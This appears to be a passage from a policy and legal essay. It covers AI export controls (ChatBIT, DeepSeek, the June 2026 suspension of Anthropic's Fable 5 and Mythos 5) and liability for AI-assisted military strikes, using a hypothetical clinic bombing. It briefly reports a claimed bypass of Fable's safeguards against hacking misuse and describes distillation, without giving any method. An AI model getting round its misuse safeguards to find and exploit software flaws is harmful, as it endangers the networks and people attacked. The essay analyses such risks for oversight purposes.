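Chinese military researchers described using Llama to build ChatBIT in their own paper, which is strong evidence that they used it. Evidence that Llama helped China's armed forces is weak, because the researchers didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and 100,000 records is very little training data. Meta said the use was unauthorised, as its licence still forbade military use at the time, and that the Llama model was outdated. Meta had broken no export rule, since the rules generally exempt software that anyone can obtain.

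The allegations about DeepSeek are more serious but mostly less certain. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official also said the company had tried to get around the chip controls by using shell companies in Southeast Asia, and had large numbers of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the US bans from China. Reuters could not verify these statements. Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully bought H800 chips.

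A military can use open weights without the developer's help, as ChatBIT's makers did with Llama, so the Chinese military's tenders for DeepSeek's models don't show whether the company cooperates. DeepSeek's contracts or staff records would be much better evidence, but the official didn't produce any.

American developers also accuse DeepSeek of distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned of this. Anthropic is well placed to detect distillation because it can see which accounts send the questions, but it competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check its logs. Even if the accusation is true, copying a commercial product doesn't establish any military use.

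### What the rules cover

The table gives the American rules as of late 2026.

| What | Rule in force | How people get around it | Evidence of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licence needed for advanced chips to China and other embargoed countries, and since November to five more countries unless the customer is American | Resale through third countries, shell companies, unlisted subsidiaries | Moderate: the Megaspeed investigation, and an unnamed official's claims about DeepSeek |
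| Closed weights | No classification of their own since the repeal of the January 2025 rule. The bureau can still act on military-intelligence users or write to a developer | Theft of the file, or distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities without the file | Moderate for distillation, mostly from the developers themselves |
| Remote access | Chips: licence needed to supply data centres that do significant work for Chinese companies. Models: no general rule, and the June 2026 order is withdrawn | False accounts, or renting through a company that hides its Chinese parent | Fairly strong that renting abroad was possible; little on military use |
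| Open weights | None once the weights are public | No need to evade anything; anyone can download the file | Strong: the ChatBIT paper and Chinese military tenders |

Export rules are weakest for open weights, the form of model that is easiest for an army to use. Chip controls only partly make up for this, because although training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, an army needs only a few servers to run a finished model for a headquarters.

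### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order was an attempt to control remote access to a model. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers it part of a "de facto AI model licensing system" (*The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, 2026). He means that developers now need the government's permission to release their best models, although no law requires it.

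On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The following week, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected users. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

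Lutnick's letter cited the rule on military-intelligence users but did not explain the danger in detail. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that he had warned of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to such users. The immediate cause of the letter seems to have been a report from another American company, whose researchers said they had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If they had, users might have been able to make Fable find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

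Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as narrow. The company had watched a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official gave a different account, blaming the company's response to the vulnerabilities. Hoefer mentions another possible motive, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But that report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

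On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards.

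OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners" on 26 June and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. Conner bases his argument on this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI would have found the request hard to refuse because it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products overnight.

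This account of the pressure on OpenAI is convincing. Whether a lasting system exists is less clear, because two cases in one month could also be improvisation. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary scheme's rules in early August but has not published them, so outsiders don't know which models the rules cover or what happens to a developer that stays out.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

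Lutnick's order depended on an unusual reading of the law. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a question doesn't release a model, because the user never sees the weights, design or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014.

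Congress seems to have shared that understanding. The Remote Access Security Act, pending in June, would give the bureau power over remote access, and it would hardly be necessary if the bureau already had that power.

The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of the technology if a foreign laboratory can rebuild much of the model from its answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is fair, but distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a large program's source code, and the people who wrote the rules had no reason to consider distillation.

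The order's breadth is harder to defend. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick restricted every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

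### A security power used for safety

In substance, much of what happened in June was safety oversight. After learning that users might be able to bypass a model's safeguards, officials had the model taken off the market, let trusted users back first, and allowed a general release once the developer had agreed to do more. A civilian safety regulator might well have taken the same steps. The voluntary scheme serves a similar purpose by letting the government check models for dangerous abilities before public release.

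The order applied only to foreign nationals, but an American criminal could misuse Fable to break into a hospital's computers just as easily as a foreign spy could. The order protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the same order while leaving the model available to American hackers.

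The order would also have hindered some safety work. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards. Its British staff are foreign nationals, so under the order they would have needed an American licence to continue. Conner says it is still unclear whether the unpublished rules would stop developers from sharing models with other governments.

The decision's other weakness was procedural. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked what tests the decision was based on, whether officials had held other companies' models to the same standard, and whether they had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem. They also asked about the consultation between agencies and the public notice that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging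 technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had conducted no review and that the law did not require one.

A safety regulator would normally have to answer such questions by publishing a standard, testing every comparable model against it, and giving the developer a chance to reply. The Commerce Department could already do some of this, because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests new models. Hoefer points out that no published standard connects the center's findings to any consequence. A developer therefore can't know which test result would prevent it from releasing a model.

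Urgency may excuse some of this. If officials believed that foreign spies could use Fable to attack American networks, they could not have spent months consulting the public. Even Conner grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He is concerned because this administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its supply-chain designation, and secrecy makes it impossible to tell a safety decision from a reprisal. The quick reversal is some evidence against a reprisal, since an administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept the restrictions longer.

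Export controls govern what foreigners receive, so the bureau can keep a model from the Chinese military but cannot restrict how the American military uses it. The bureau's action is the clearest case so far of a civilian agency forcing a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but the same power could not address concerns about targeting at Central Command.

### Arguments for and against the controls

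The main argument for export controls is that other limits don't work on foreign armies. China's armed forces can ignore Anthropic's usage policy and American statutes, but they can't easily make the best chips themselves. Supporters also argue that a government may act too late if it waits for proof that a model gives an enemy a new ability, because it can't take the ability back once it has spread. Hoefer, who doesn't take a side, thinks critics of the controls underrate this point.

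He contrasts it with a test of added risk, based on whether a model lets an enemy do anything that other available models don't. Anthropic defended Fable with this kind of argument. The test is fairer to developers and would lead to fewer bans, but it is harder to apply because officials would have to know what every leading model can do, including the Chinese ones. A ban on any model with a sensitive ability is much easier to administer, but nearly every advanced model has such an ability.

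William Reinsch, who once ran the export-control system, is sceptical of both strict controls and unrestricted sales. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that strict controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption led buyers to find or develop other suppliers, which deprived American companies of the revenue they needed for their next products. But he thinks selling American technology everywhere guarantees that some of it will reach China and Russia. He concludes that the US does better to "run faster" than to try to trip its rival, which is sensible advice about commercial competition but less helpful if the worry is that a particular army will use a particular model next year.

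There are already signs of the reaction Reinsch describes. Within a week of the June order, *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the order was spurring other countries to seek their own AI. A hospital in Canada that lost Fable overnight would have good reason to prefer a model that Washington can't switch off. The obvious choice is an open-weight model, and many of the best ones are Chinese.

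This is also the main objection to controlling American open weights. One essay in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy the openness that makes such models useful. Another Just Security essay predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models without slowing China. Both arguments are strong while Chinese developers publish models that are nearly as good. They would be weaker if an American company were about to publish a model far ahead of anything else, because delaying its release would keep a foreign army from using it.

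A delay is useful only before publication, because a developer can't recall open weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses. Some officials have suggested export controls on Chinese open models in response to the alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. An American export rule seems unlikely to stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing model weights, though the US government could restrict their use in the US.

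US law may prevent the government from banning the publication of model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open weights.

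The case for controls is therefore strongest for chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, but selling H200s to China while restricting what Chinese companies can rent in Malaysia undermines the policy. For closed models, the government needs a way to stop a dangerous release quickly, but a secret letter about foreign military intelligence is a poor way to do it. Conner suggests that Congress create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The bureau could also improve its existing system by publishing technical thresholds for the abilities that worry it, which Mayer Brown says the rules already allow. Developers would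 then know before a launch whether they needed permission.

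## Who can be held to account when an AI-assisted strike goes wrong

Usage policies, tests and export controls apply before a strike. If a strike still kills the wrong people, their families could blame any of five parties: the state, the commander who approved the attack, the analyst who prepared the target, the integrator that built the application, or the developer that trained the model. The families would have to prove different things against each.

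Courts have hardly begun to consider this question. Bo (2025) noted in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting. No such case appears to have followed, so any example has to be hypothetical.

Suppose a language model summarizes 60 pages of reports on a building that a militia used as its headquarters. The summary leaves out a line on page 41 that says a charity opened a clinic there two months ago. An analyst accepts the summary without opening the reports. A commander approves a strike on the building, and 14 patients and nurses die.

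### The state

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. A claimant must show that the forces' conduct broke one of the state's obligations, but usually doesn't have to show that anyone meant harm. The relevant obligation is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The US never ratified the protocol but accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

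The claim in the clinic case is fairly strong, because the army had the crucial line in its own files. The army could reply that nobody had time to read 60 pages, which would be convincing if the militia was about to fire rockets from the building but not if planners had a week. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify also includes making sure the software is accurate and reliable. If so, an army that had never tested how often its model omits such lines could be in breach even if the analyst and the commander did their best.

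Finding a court to hear the case is the harder problem. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and the US withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some wrongs, but it excludes combat and harm suffered abroad, so victims can't easily sue in American courts either.

States sometimes negotiate payment. The US paid $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and $28 million for the damage to the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But Iran and China could press their claims for years, which the patients of a small clinic probably couldn't do.

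### The commander

A prosecutor could charge the commander with intentionally attacking civilians. Bo notes that the International Criminal Court requires direct intent for war crimes of this kind. The commander thought the building was a headquarters, so the charge would fail. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but that standard would help the prosecutor only if the commander had known of a serious risk, for example because testers had warned that the model often missed details in long documents.

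The alternative is command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Customary law uses "had reason to know", which courts have generally read as requiring some information that should have alerted the commander. Both standards are easier to meet than intent, but they apply only if a subordinate committed a crime, so they do not cover a case where the analyst only made a mistake.

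Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to get around this by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to make sure it was properly tested, step in to prevent violations, and seek out information about its faults instead of trusting assurances. These duties describe a careful commander well but are a weaker basis for a conviction, because Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent, and without intent the software can't commit the crime for which the commander would answer. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly.

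Scharf and Bazzy also worry that AI systems may learn and change in ways a commander can't follow. This is less of a problem for a model like Claude Gov, whose weights stay the same until the Pentagon installs a new version.

American military law offers a charge that is easier to prove. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) suggests dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor would have to prove that the commander had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that the commander meant to hit a clinic. The case would depend on whether any rule or established practice required the commander to check the original reports. If the rule required only "appropriate" judgment, the charge would be hard to prove.

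Other armies have the same difficulty. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to judge a recommendation from software they did not build and cannot fully audit. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard for that decision.

The armed forces also decide whether to bring charges. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) begins with the 2015 American airstrike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The commanding general told the Senate that the strike was a mistake. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. The Minab inquiry is a fact-finding investigation under Army Regulation 15-6, and an unnamed official quoted by Lawfare said it would determine "how this mistake happened". Investigators who assume from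 the start that a strike was a mistake may not look hard for recklessness.

### The analyst

The analyst is the easiest person to blame. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She fears courts may treat the operators of targeting software the same way.

A war-crimes charge fails against the analyst for the same reason as against the commander. A dereliction charge is possible if the analyst ignored orders to open the reports. But if headquarters expected 200 summaries a shift, which left about two minutes for each, the analyst could fairly say that nobody could have followed those orders. The officer who set the quota would be more to blame, but that officer never saw the clinic's file and would say that the analyst was supposed to check it.

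### The integrator and the developer

Criminal charges against company staff would be hard to sustain. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and under the Rome Statute someone who helps with a crime is liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. In the clinic case, there is no crime that staff could have helped with. Lawyers are still debating how the statute applies to suppliers, for example in *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog.

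Command responsibility depends on effective control, which Anthropic loses once it hands over the model. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal to treat developers as de facto commanders of their systems is therefore unconvincing for a company in Anthropic's position.

A civil suit for negligence is more realistic. The families would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that the carelessness caused the deaths. They would first have to find out why the line went missing:

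- The application may have passed only the first 40 pages to the model. That would be the integrator's fault.
- The model may have received all 60 pages and overlooked the line. The developer would then be the natural defendant.
- The standing instructions may have told the model to report only military activity. Whoever wrote them, possibly the army itself, would be responsible.

All three faults could produce exactly the same summary.

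Even if the model was at fault, the developer could say that every language model sometimes omits information and that it never promised otherwise. The families would have a stronger case if the developer's own tests had shown frequent omissions in long documents and it had sold the model for targeting without disclosing this. The developer would also argue that the analyst and the commander each had a chance to catch the error, so the human approval that the Pentagon presents as a safeguard would help the company in court.

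### What protects American contractors

Three doctrines could block such a suit in the US.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

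The government contractor defence fits general-purpose models badly. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court repeated that the defence generally does not apply to a "stock model", or where the specifications don't mention the alleged defect. The Pentagon did not design ChatGPT or Claude, and nobody can write a precise specification for every answer a model will give. The position is less clear for a customised version. If the Pentagon specified a model that rarely refuses, its developer might have a defence against a suit over the model's failure to refuse, but no specification would have required the model to leave out clinics.

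The requirement to warn gives developers a good reason to tell the Pentagon how their models fail. A developer that had warned in writing about its model's problem with long documents would be in a much better position than one that had said nothing, though it would still have to meet the other two conditions.

The second protection comes from the combatant-activities exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act. It protects only the government, but some lower courts had extended it to contractors working with the military in war zones. *Hencely* narrowed that extension. A soldier injured by a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had sued Fluor, the contractor that was supposed to supervise the bomber, a worker on the base. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the suit could continue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's alleged carelessness.

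After *Hencely*, a contractor needs to show that the suit really challenges a military decision. The choice to bomb the clinic was one, but the integrator's choice to cut off documents after 40 pages probably wasn't, unless the Pentagon had asked for it. A court could therefore let the families sue over the software but not over the decision to attack, though the two would be difficult to separate at trial.

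The state secrets privilege is the most serious obstacle. It lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and judges sometimes dismiss a whole case because it can't proceed safely without that evidence. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary accused of planning flights that took CIA prisoners to be tortured. The privilege applies to a general-purpose model just as it does to a missile, because it doesn't depend on who designed the product. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Hencely* how the privilege would apply, but Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that such trials could involve demands for sensitive documents and the questioning of commanders.

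Foreign victims have also lost another way to sue. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), people who said China had persecuted them for their religious beliefs sued Cisco for developing surveillance technology that helped the authorities find them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law. The Supreme Court held that the statute does not allow suits for aiding and abetting, and that courts may not create new kinds of claims under it, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*. The families in the clinic case could still try an ordinary negligence claim.

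### Suits and complaints so far

No one appears to have sued an AI supplier over a particular strike. The closest cases concern Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data-protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's handling of Israeli military data. A year later, a coalition of legal and human-rights groups sent the company a second warning that its contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). Such a warning could later help prove that Microsoft's executives knew of the risk.

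Iran's UN envoy alleged in November that the US had used Palantir's and Anthropic's systems to select some 2,000 targets in four days of fighting (NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026)). Iran is a party to the war, and its allegation alone is weak evidence of what either system did. Nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others the same month, but they seek to stop the development of more advanced AI, not to win compensation for anyone harmed by a strike (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)).

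### Secret prompts and retired models

A claimant in the clinic case would need the prompt, the summary and the documents behind it, all of which are classified. Secrecy is a smaller problem in a criminal trial, since federal courts and courts-martial have procedures for classified evidence. The families in a civil suit have no comparable right to see that evidence, and the developer may be unable to help them because it never received the prompts.

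Investigators may also find that the model used in the strike has since been replaced. The Pentagon replaced Claude in the Maven Smart System while the Minab inquiry was still unpublished. Schwarz argues in *The impossibility of responsible military AI governance* that constant revision is inherent to these systems. If nobody keeps the old version, investigators can test only its successor.

Keeping the model does not fully solve the problem. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different summaries. Suppose investigators run the clinic prompt 100 times and seven summaries omit the line. This shows that the model had a fault testers could have found, but it does not show what the analyst saw. If none of the summaries omit the line, 100 runs are still too few to rule out an occasional omission.

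### Whether there is a gap in responsibility

The clinic case seems to support those who see a gap, because 14 people are dead and no one is clearly guilty of a crime. Bo argues that AI spreads control among programmers, analysts, commanders and the people who label training data, until responsibility may be "effectively erased". Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI firms, whose systems shape decisions for which soldiers remain formally responsible.

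Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer whose work Bo criticises, replies that this gap has always existed. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime either, so weapons that use AI are a concern only if they make the gap larger. His argument is about autonomous weapons, but it also applies to the clinic case. If a tired human assistant had written the summary, the state would still be responsible and the commander would still not have committed a war crime.

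Bo answers that the comparison is hard to make, because people and machines cause errors together and armies don't publish figures on human error. Investigators can ask a human assistant why the line was missing, but software can keep an exact record of what it received and produced, which a tired person can't be expected to do. With good logs, an AI-assisted strike could be easier to investigate than one without AI.

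Even with logs, prosecutors would have to prove criminal intent, and in the clinic case the logs would probably show that everyone made an honest mistake. Scharf and Bazzy think judges can adapt existing law to such cases, while other lawyers want to change the law. Hathaway and Khan propose legal responsibility for recklessness, which would cover a commander who ignored warnings about the model but not one who never received any. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed collective liability, either strict or based on risk, for those who design, deploy or supervise a system despite foreseeable harm.

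Strict liability would help victims' families most, since they would not have to prove fault. Applying it to developers might lead them to refuse military work or demand that the Pentagon cover their losses. It makes more sense to apply it to the state, which chooses the targets, sets the pace of operations and can afford to pay. Lawfare similarly argues that private companies shouldn't be expected to guard against the misuse of military AI.

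### Records that would be enough

Some of the bills before Congress would require records of AI-assisted targeting. To settle the clinic case, investigators would need at least the following.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, standing instructions, documents supplied, settings and output | Whether the application, the instructions or the model lost the line about the clinic |
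| A sealed copy of the model and the application | How often the fault recurs |
| Test results and the supplier's warnings, with the names of those who received them | Whether the commander, the integrator or the developer knew of the risk |
| Which reports the analyst and the commander opened, and for how long | Whether either checked the summary |
| The checking rules and workload on that shift | Whether there was a duty to check, and time to do it |
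| The edit history of the target's file | When the army learned of the clinic |

Limited storage does not excuse the army from keeping the model and its logs. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on an ordinary hard drive, and the logs, which are mostly text, are much smaller. The army would have to keep both until any inquiry and court case had ended, which could take years.

Someone outside the chain of command would also need the right to open these records. Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigations with binding access, modelled on international aviation rules. The US has no such system. In July 2026, Brian Hudson wrote in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that after grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit and publicly account for what happened. An independent investigator could keep the prompts secret and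 still tell the families why the summary left out the clinic and whether anyone had ignored a warning.
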